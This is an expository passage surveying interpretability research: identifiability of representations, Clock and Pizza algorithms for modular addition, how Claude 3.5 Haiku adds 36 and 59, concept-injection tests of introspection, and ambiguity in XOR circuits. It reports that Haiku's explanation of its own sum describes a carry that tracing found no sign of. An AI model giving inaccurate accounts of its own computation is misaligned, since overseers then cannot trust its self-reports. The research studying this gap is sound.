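The lists (a, b) and (s, d) are related by an invertible linear map, so each number in either list is a weighted sum of the numbers in the other. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that, under a mild condition, such a map connects the final lists of any two models whose final lists have the same length and which assign the same probabilities to every token after every prompt. The theorem covers GPT-2 and GPT-3, among many other models.

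The proof uses the fact that the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. In the version of the small model that stores a and b, the third token's logit minus the second's is a, and the first token's logit minus the second's is a − b. In the version that stores s and d, these differences are (s + d)/2 and d. Because the two versions assign the same probabilities, (s + d)/2 = a and d = a − b, which gives s = a + b. The same solution holds for every prompt because the weights of the last step are fixed after training.

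For lists of M numbers, M independent differences of this kind give the equation f₂(x) = A f₁(x), where f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the two models' final lists after the prompt x, and A is the same invertible matrix for all prompts. Getting M independent differences requires at least M + 1 tokens. GPT-2 easily has enough, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

If a weighted sum of the numbers in one such model's final list shows whether a sentence is a question, some weighted sum of the numbers in the other model's list will show the same. But a single number in one model may correspond to a mixture of many in the other, just as a is half the sum of s and d, so a researcher can't assume that both models have a unit for questions. The theorem also covers only the final list, which the two models could compute by quite different steps in earlier layers.

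### When nearly equal outputs do not

Two language models that started from different random weights never agree exactly, so their probabilities can at best be nearly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models with nearly equal probabilities need not have nearly the same representations. They measure the difference between two models by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, weighted by the first model's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability for an answer to the second's. It is zero only if the probabilities are identical.

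A simplified version of their construction has two models that sort pictures into cats, dogs, cars and trucks. Both represent each kind of picture as an arrow of length 1 in a plane. The first model's arrows for cats, dogs, cars and trucks point east, north, west and south. The second swaps dogs and cars, so its arrows for dogs point west and its arrows for cars point north. In each model, the weights for a label form an arrow of length ρ pointing the same way as the arrows for pictures with that label. For a picture of a cat, the logits are ρ for "cat", 0 for the two labels whose arrows are at right angles to the picture's, and −ρ for the label whose arrow points the opposite way.

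With ρ = 5, both models give "cat" a probability of 0.987 for this picture. They differ only on the unlikely answers. The first gives "dog" 0.0066 and "car" 0.00004, and the second swaps these two values. The divergence between the models is 0.033. It falls to about 0.00045 with ρ = 10 and approaches zero as ρ increases. Yet no linear map connects the two sets of arrows, however large ρ is. In the first model the arrows for cats and cars point in opposite directions, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in the second they are at right angles.

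The two models differ in the probabilities they assign to answers they almost never give. The divergence gives these answers very little weight, even though the ratio of the probabilities of "dog" and "car" differs enormously between the models. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, and prove that two models close by this measure must have similar representations.

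The problem also arises in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and found that some performed similarly well but had substantially different representations, apparently for much the same reason as in the proof. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer by the new distance and to have more similar representations. The construction with arrows works because both models are almost certain of one answer. A language model often divides its probability among several plausible next words, which gives an observer more to compare, so its representations may be less free to vary.

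### Having the weights and knowing the algorithm

The people who train a network have all its weights, so they don't need to infer them from outputs. They can calculate the output for any input, and they could distinguish the two networks that output the larger of a and b. The first network's weights are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1) into the three units, and 1, 1 and −1 out of them. But someone could use these weights to calculate a thousand outputs correctly without noticing that each was the larger of the two inputs. To know the algorithm, they would also need to know that the first unit computes how much a exceeds b, and that the other two together supply b.

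For a finite automaton, an algorithm can turn the full table of states into the minimal machine, which is often a good summary of what the automaton does. Nobody has a comparable procedure for large neural networks. He, Wu and colleagues knew every weight in their parity networks but still had to swap activations to find out which units carried the parity. Even when every weight is known, several rival explanations may remain, as they do for some very small networks that compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

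## Two ways a network can learn modular addition

Several groups of researchers have looked inside neural networks that do modular addition, and they disagree about how many algorithms the networks use. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. This is addition modulo 12, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 12. Any positive whole number p can replace 12, and the answers then range from 0 to p − 1.

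### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and tested it on the rest. The network quickly memorised the training pairs but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

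The weights showed that the network represented each number as an angle. Its starting list for a number a contained cos wa and sin wa, the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so each number sits k/113 of a turn further round the circle than the one before. The network used five such circles, each with its own frequency, given by k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar periodic features in a network that generated images, with the numbers shown as pictures.

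### The Clock

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave the name "Clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, and reported a second one, the "Pizza". Both begin by placing a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b at the point (cos wb, sin wb). The Clock then takes two steps:

1. It multiplies the coordinates to find the point at the angle of the sum. The formulas are cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
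2. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc, which equals cos w(a + b − c). This is 1 for the right answer and less for every other.

To compute 11 + 3 modulo 12, the numbers are placed like the hours on a clock, with 11 at 330° and 3 at 90°. The first step combines their coordinates, (0.866, −0.5) and (0, 1), to give (0.5, 0.866). This point is at 60°, the position of 2. The candidate 2 scores 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866 each.

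On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. In Nanda and colleagues' network, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle with k = 14, where the right answer scores 1. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 on the circle with k = 35, so adding the scores from several circles puts the right answer well ahead.

The first step requires multiplying a function of a by a function of b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information from one position by a weight that can depend on another position. Zhong and colleagues wanted to know what a network would do without this ability.

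### The Pizza

The Pizza averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. By a standard identity, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor is a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. The absolute value of the first factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, is the midpoint's distance L from the centre.

The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. If the answer is 2 modulo 12, for example, a + b is 2 or 14, so half the angle of the sum is 30° or 210°, which are opposite directions. To find the answer, the network has to determine which line the midpoint is on. The algorithm gets its name from the slices these lines cut the disc into.

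The network must therefore double the angle and ignore which end of the line the midpoint is on. Absolute values can do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Two rectified linear units are enough to compute an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). If the midpoint is (x, y), the network can compute

- X = |x| − |y|, which is roughly L cos w(a + b), and
- Y = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2, which is roughly L sin w(a + b).

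It then scores c by X cos wc + Y sin wc, which is roughly L cos w(a + b − c), the Clock's score multiplied by L.

For 11 + 3, the midpoint of (0.866, −0.5) and (0, 1) is (0.433, 0.25), which lies at 30°, half a radius from the centre. The formulas give X = 0.183 and Y = 0.354, so candidate 2 scores 0.40, ahead of 3 with 0.35 and 1 with 0.34. The exact score for 2 would be 0.5, so the approximation is crude. Trained networks get closer by using more units. Zhong and colleagues counted 44 units for a single circle in one network, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) treats the sum over such units as an approximation to an integral. The integral equals L cos w(a + b − c) up to a constant factor.

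The table compares the two algorithms, without approximation errors, on four sums that all equal 2 modulo 12.

| Sum | Angle between the two points | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza fails on the last sum because 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also the centre, although 11 + 5 equals 4, so midpoints on this circle can't distinguish the two sums. If p is odd, as in Zhong and colleagues' experiments with p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but L can still be as low as 0.027.

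Networks make up for this by running several Pizzas at once, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one of its circles, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles still answered every problem correctly.

The Pizza network had also formed circles on which every angle was doubled. On these circles, 10 and 4 would both be at 240°, and 11 and 5 would both be at 300°, so the two pairs no longer have the same midpoint. The network takes the point opposite the midpoint as the answer, which gives 60° (the number 2) for the first pair and 120° (the number 4) for the second. These circles appeared early in training, and the finished network relied on them much less.

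### Traces in the logits

Both algorithms can give the right answer to every sum, so a list of final answers would not tell them apart. The logits would, because in a Pizza, unlike in a Clock, the logit of the right answer depends on how far apart a and b are. An observer who had only the network's probabilities could see this difference too, because in a Pizza the distance between a and b also affects the gaps between the logits, which determine the probabilities.

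Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure they called distance irrelevance. For each difference a − b, they calculated the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit across all pairs with that difference. They then divided the average of these standard deviations by the standard deviation over all pairs. If the difference alone determined the logit, the result would be 0. Their example of a Pizza scored 0.17, and their example of a Clock scored 0.85.

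A perfect Clock would have no score, because it gives every right answer the same logit and the measure would be 0 divided by 0. Real Clocks score high because their logits vary with a + b. Zhong and colleagues did not expect to find this variation, and they suspected that small errors in the last step caused it.

Their second measure, gradient symmetricity, requires access to the network's internals. It compares how a logit responds to a tiny change in the representation of a with how it responds to the same change in the representation of b. Both changes have the same effect if the network uses only the midpoint of the two representations, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing a depends on b. A value of 1 means the two responses always point in the same direction. The Pizza scored 0.994 and the Clock 0.334.

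Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the Pizza network and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance, and the Clock formula 75.4% to 75.6%. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might therefore have thought that it fitted fairly well.

Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric combination of the two points' coordinates contains cos(w(a − b)/2) if it only scales and adds them. Finding the factor L in the logits is therefore good evidence that the network adds the points before doing anything non-linear, but it does not show which units double the angle afterwards. Zhong and colleagues treat this output pattern as the defining feature of a Pizza, rather than any particular circuit.

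### Which networks learned which algorithm

The Clock example was an ordinary one-layer transformer. The Pizza example was the same kind of network with its attention weights all fixed at the same value, so that attention could only add. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks between these extremes by mixing fixed and learned attention in different proportions. At a width of 128 (the length of the list for each position), mostly fixed attention led to Pizzas and mostly learned attention led to Clocks, with a fairly sharp transition. In wider networks, the transition came at a larger share of learned attention. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the layers of ordinary units gaining more from extra width than attention does.

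This is only a tendency. After several attempts, the researchers obtained a Pizza from a transformer with a width of 1,024 and fully learned attention, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. They also suggested that networks near the transition could be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. In one network with learned attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

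Removing attention is not enough to produce a Pizza either. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks without attention that received a and b as two separate blocks of numbers. The networks that grokked used angles, but checks of their algorithm did not indicate a Pizza. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that networks without attention behaved very differently when they received the two representations side by side than when they received them added together.

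Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers passed their test for a circular arrangement of the numbers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The test was strict, so some of the others may have been nearly circular, but some clearly were not, including one that arranged the numbers along a line. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular arrangement "a robust empirical regularity" and cites Zhong and colleagues among others.

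### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention all carry out the same abstract algorithm. They derive this algorithm from the Chinese remainder theorem, which can break a problem about remainders into smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, for example, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

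The theorem doesn't help with a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. A unit that works with one circle is active only when the answer lies on a certain arc of that circle, which gives a rough clue to the answer. The right answer is on the active arcs of every circle, but a wrong answer is usually missing from some, so the right answer gets the highest total when the clues are added up. They prove that the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of p. In the trained networks they examined, the number of circles closely followed a logarithmic curve, whichever architecture they used.

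They also found that most units in the first layer after attention receive the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. In networks without attention, they could replace the units in every layer with fitted waves of this kind and keep 100% accuracy. In the later layers of transformers, they also needed waves in a + b.

This account explains why networks use a handful of circles rather than one or fifty, which the Clock and Pizza formulas don't explain. It doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, because it describes the same networks more coarsely. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a method for searching a graph, which one programmer may implement with a linked list and another with a queue, and they say that its features can come from "very different pizza or clock circuits".

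Some of the same researchers later made a claim that does conflict with the earlier work. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) say that both kinds of transformer use the same algorithm, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They took a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and plotted the inputs to a group of units that shared a frequency in each network, for every pair of numbers. If attention had already computed the angle of the sum, the points would lie on the rim of a circle. In both networks the points filled a disc, as the midpoints between pairs of points on a circle would.

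Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four kinds. They recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most, and by this measure the two kinds of transformer were nearly indistinguishable. The two kinds overlapped substantially on distance irrelevance. This is good evidence that ordinary transformers do a lot of averaging, and that Zhong and colleagues' measures do not separate networks cleanly into two groups.

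Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' evidence against the Clock is weaker than their claim. Their theorem rules out the Clock, but it assumes that every unit receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, and no sum of that kind contains the products that a Clock needs. However, they report in their appendix that some units in transformers with learned attention also receive a wave in a + b. They call this a weak non-linearity produced by attention, but one would also expect it from a partial Clock. Gradient symmetricity still separated the two kinds of transformer fairly well, with a statistical distance of 0.77, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance. They even conclude from these measures that both kinds are far from simply adding the two points.

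The logits of Nanda and colleagues' original network are also evidence against a pure Pizza. Because L varies from pair to pair, the Clock formula can explain at most about 81% of the variance in a Pizza's logits (the exact limit for large p is 8/π²). In their network it explained 95%, though a mixture of the two algorithms could produce that figure. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard transformer as running the Clock, which fits the logit evidence better than the first-layer evidence.

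The dispute is partly about what happens inside a particular network and partly about the level of description. Whether a network with learned attention multiplies, averages or does some of each is a factual question, and the answer may differ between circles in the same network. Whether a Clock and a Pizza count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" should cover. Like the two networks that output the larger of a and b, they reach the same result through different intermediate quantities.

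A poor choice of description can also make similar algorithms look unrelated. Networks that multiply modulo p seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested that they worked differently from networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they use only a few if the numbers are first relabelled by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ (since 27 leaves a remainder of 6), so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, or 5. With the numbers arranged in order of these exponents, the network is adding on a circle, as networks trained on addition do.

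Networks can also differ in how they implement the same algorithm. Sager and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights on the same data, and changed only how strongly each unit's incoming weights responded to errors. The networks learned the same algorithm, but one version spread it over the equivalent of about 254 of the 256 units in its first hidden layer and the other over about 154. The version that used more units kept more of its accuracy after the researchers deleted units at random, while the other learned subtraction about twice as fast.

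McCracken and colleagues' description is enough to estimate how many circles a network will need for a larger p. To predict which sums a network will get wrong when it has only one circle left, we need to know whether it averages, as a Pizza does, or multiplies, as a Clock does. In that case, only a Pizza fails on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle.

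## A language model that adds, and its own account of how

Unlike the small networks that learned modular addition, a language model can answer questions about how it got a result. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its explanation did not match what they had found.

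### A rough size and an exact last digit

Lindsey and colleagues describe the computation in terms of features, artificial units that are each active for inputs with a recognisable property. They found several paths through the model, which fall roughly into two groups. In one group, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of final digits, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

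Together, the two results determine the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only needs to be within 5 of the correct sum. The estimate here is 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. The method taught in school gets the tens digit by adding 3, 5 and a carried 1. The model's method needs no separate carry because it estimates the whole sum.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) shows why the model needs something like the step with the pair of digits. Suppose a unit receives g(a) + h(b), where g(a) depends only on the first number and h(b) only on the second, and is active when the total is above zero. A unit for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so g(1) + h(4) + g(2) + h(3) must be positive. But these four amounts are also the combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the unit must be active for at least one of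 those as well. A single layer of units therefore can't recognise sums in general, though it can recognise particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, which a later layer can group by their sums.

### How the researchers traced the sum

Most units in a language model respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the blocks of the model that contain these units. It has 30 million features, but only about 235 are active on an average token. To study a prompt, they fixed the attention weights at their values in the original model and added a correction wherever the features failed to reproduce the original's activations. The substitute then gave exactly the same output as the original.

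With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. The researchers could therefore start at the answer, 95, and work backwards to find what had contributed to it. They discarded the weaker contributions and grouped similar features by hand.

To label the features, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. This corrected some of their earlier mistakes. For example, after looking at ordinary text, they had mislabeled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5.

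The substitute might reach the same output by different steps, so the researchers tested their account by changing the activity of features in the original model. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, the estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing the features for the rough size of the two numbers weakened the estimate but not the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the paths are largely separate. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91. Adding 6 to 6 would have suggested 92, which casts doubt on the idea that the model reached 98 by adding 9 to 9.

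Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They knew beforehand which last digit the swap should produce, so this result is stronger evidence than the 98.

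Much remains unexplained. The features' reconstruction error averaged 21.7% for Haiku as a whole, not for this sum in particular. Corrections for such errors appear in the traced computation as inputs with no known cause. Because the method holds attention fixed, it can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why. The interventions were coarse, since the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers where this had the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

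### Looking for the carried one

The answers 98 and 1998 do not by themselves rule out the school method, because 9 + 9 produces a carry just as 6 + 9 does. Better evidence against it is that the estimate survived when the last-digit path was weak, since in the school method the tens digit depends on the last digits. A sharper test would be to replace the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 2 and 3, which gives the same last digit without a carry. The school method would then give 85, while the two-path method would still give 95.

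*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of studying networks' internals, includes a test for a carry in one of Meta's openly available Llama language models. The researchers used interchange interventions, which replace some of the model's activations on one sum with those from another. For example, some activations from 36 + 52 = 88, which has no carry, could be replaced with those from a sum that has one. At first, the researchers seemed to have found the carry in the middle layers.

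| Source sum | Prediction if the activations hold the carry | Prediction if they hold the answer's tens digit |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | 98 | 98 |
| 17 + 15 = 32 | 98 | 38 |

The original test used pairs like the one in the first row, where both hypotheses predict the same answer. When the researchers chose the source sums at random, the carry hypothesis failed completely. The activations probably held the tens digit instead of a carry. This shows that a badly chosen set of interventions can appear to confirm a carry, though it doesn't rule out one elsewhere in the model.

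Mistakes provide evidence about carrying too. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that when leading models of 2025 added long numbers, most of their errors were either misalignments, in which the model shifted one of the numbers, or "close carry" errors, in which it carried when two digits summed to 9 or failed to carry when they summed to 10. Together these made up 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A model that estimated whether to carry would probably make close carry errors, whereas someone who merely forgot to carry would do so as often when the digits summed to 17 as when they summed to 10. However, these sums were much longer than 36 + 59, and the models may use other methods for them.

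*The Shape of Addition* (2026) infers a model's internal carry from such mistakes, treating a digit that is 1 too low as a missed carry. This inference assumes the model added the digits themselves correctly. Without that assumption, an estimate slightly too low would explain the same error.

### Heuristics and helices

Two other studies describe addition in language models differently. In one of them, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", simple rules carried out by individual units. For example, one unit in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it helps raise the logit of 158, as do units that respond to other properties of the calculation.

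Researchers found that about 200 units in each of Llama3-8B's later layers were enough for the model to do arithmetic, and they classified 91% of these units as heuristics of types they had defined. When they switched off all the units of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29%, from an initial 95%, on problems where that heuristic applied, and fell less on other problems. The heuristics clearly matter, but the number that apply to a problem doesn't explain which problems the model gets wrong. The problems it failed had more matching heuristics on average than those it solved, though the heuristics gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

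Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this arrangement a generalised helix, because a line and a single circle together trace a helix.

On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is the same as 180° once a full turn is subtracted, and 180° is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, they are at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on this circle, so a model with slightly inaccurate angles would get only the approximate size of the answer from it. On the first circle, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart,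 which makes the last digit much easier to determine.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with values calculated from the helix formula for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21. Inserting the right number's real activations raised it by 8.34, and using a polynomial with the same number of terms as the helix raised it by 3.09. They also found a helix for the answer at the last token. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 appear to build this helix, and later layers appear to convert it into logits.

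They call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that turns the angles of the two numbers into the angle of the sum. The results therefore support the helix more strongly than the Clock. Periodic patterns alone would be even weaker evidence, since *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports them even in classical word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words and perform no addition.

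Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models alone cannot explain their different descriptions. The descriptions are largely compatible because the helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual units do with them. A unit that is active for answers ending in 5 could be responding to the circle that repeats every 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas for GPT-J's units retained roughly 75% of the real units' performance. Haiku's exact last digit and rough estimate would also fit a model that used a small circle and a large one.

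Nikankin and colleagues say the heuristics are unrelated and the models use no robust algorithm, whereas a helix for the answer would give many of the later heuristics a common source. Damaging that helix should then disrupt all of those heuristics together. Ameisen and colleagues found that features build on one another in what they call a "graph of heuristics", but they also found features for numbers beginning with 9 or 95, which waves with these few periods do not describe. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods, and the answer's helix mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. A mixture of methods seems most likely, and Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models commonly use simple heuristics alongside more general mechanisms.

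Models also use their addition mechanism for problems that don't look like ordinary sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They report that Llama-3.1-8B turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. Counting six months forward around a circle of twelve would give the same answer. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), just 28 units in layer 18 perform the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

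### The model's explanation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its answer described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When they traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same kinds of features as before. The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine 6 with 9 to find the last digit, but they found no sign of the carry or of the separate addition of the tens.

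They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition by different processes. Training adjusted the model's weights until it gave the right sums, while the model learned how to explain addition from the explanations in its training text. People who explain addition usually describe carrying, so the model would probably have given this reply whichever method it used. The reply is therefore almost no evidence for one method over the other, and asking the model leads back to Quine's circle.

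When a model writes out its steps before it answers, the written carry becomes part of the input for the next step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that changes the written carry and leaves the rest of the working the same. If the next digit changes to match, the written carry is helping to produce the answer, regardless of how the model adds when it answers at once.

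### Reports of an injected concept

To test whether a model can ever report on its internal states, researchers need a state that they know about and that the model couldn't infer from its training text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created such states by concept injection. The experimenter records the activations that represent a concept such as "bread", adds them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. In other trials the experimenter injects nothing, to measure how often the model falsely reports an injected thought.

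In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials with the best settings. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that the production models Lindsey tested raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) broadly replicates the result with two openly available models and 821 concepts, and reports no false alarms in 30 trials with Qwen or 50 with Llama. With so few trials, the true rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

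Success also depends on the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts. The model reported an injection in at least 32% of trials for 242 of them, and less often for the rest.

The case for limited self-knowledge is that a model that says "yes" more often in trials with an injection must be using information from its own activations, because nothing in the visible conversation or the training text shows which trials those are. The replication found that, at least for injections at some layers, agreement with false claims did not rise to the same level, so a general inclination to say "yes" does not fully explain the result.

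Naming the concept is weaker evidence than noticing the injection, because adding the activations for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it knows anything about its own state. In the replication, Qwen and Llama often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". They may have detected something unusual and then made up a plausible answer, much as Haiku did about the carry. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* also cites evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input, which suggests that they are sensitive to anything unusual.

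*Latent Introspection* (2026) offers evidence that models have access to more than this. The researchers injected one of nine concepts into earlier activations of a Qwen model. Its later responses and activations carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about which concept was injected; perfect identification would require 3.17 bits. Detecting only that something was wrong would provide no information about which concept it was. The result is compatible with the wrong guesses in the replication, because a model can give the right concept a slightly higher probability even if its most likely answer is wrong. The researchers do not claim that the model monitors itself. The injected concept may simply persist in its activations, where later steps can use it to answer the question.

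*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts Lindsey's four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, this influence must not pass through text the model has already produced, and the model must represent the state as its own rather than just translate it into words. Concept injection tests the first two conditions well. Most of the disagreement is about the last, which is much harder to establish. Haiku's remark about the carry is inaccurate, and its correct remark about 6 and 9 has not been shown to depend causally on the state it describes.

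Training can make reports more reliable. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* includes a model trained to report injections. It detected injections of directions it had not seen in training with a d′ of 5.15. This statistic is the distance, in standard deviations, between the responses with and without an injection, and a value of 5.15 would allow false-alarm and miss rates of about 0.5% each. The result shows that the test can detect this ability when a model has it.

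*Introspective Coupling* (2026) provides evidence against the view that such reports only repeat the training data. The researchers trained models to predict how their own answers would change if the input were different. The models' behaviour drifted during this training while the behaviour described in the examples stayed fixed, yet the models came to describe their new behaviour better than the behaviour in the examples. A model could still predict its answers without knowing how it computes them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines the harder task of whether a model can learn to explain its own internal workings better than another model can explain them.

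Researchers could test Haiku's account of addition in a similar way. They could reverse the features for a number ending in 6, so that the model answers 98, and keep them reversed while asking how it got that answer. If it again described adding 6 and 9, its explanation would probably come from the question and from what people usually say about addition. If it reported that the 6 had somehow dropped out of the calculation, and did so only when those features were reversed, its reports would be evidence about that part of the mechanism.

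## A network that computes XOR: many explanations after looking inside

Claude 3.5 Haiku is too large for anyone to check every possible explanation of how it adds. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could check nearly every explanation of a certain kind. They knew all the weights and could change any activation, yet they usually found many explanations that passed the standard tests and seemed to contradict one another.

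The main example is XOR, which is 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could build it from simpler logical steps in several ways. It could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether at most one is, then output 1 if both are true. Or it could compute whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true. Both methods give the same output for every input.

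### Two ways to search

Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task alone, and then work out what its units compute. Others start with an algorithm that would do the task and look for where the network carries out its steps. Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies on an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each.

In the circuit-first search, the researchers ran every possible part of the network on its own and called a part a perfect circuit if it still got every answer right. For each unit in a perfect circuit, they chose a threshold, counted activations above it as 1 and below it as 0, and checked whether the result matched a logic gate (a simple operation such as AND or OR) applied to that unit's inputs. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

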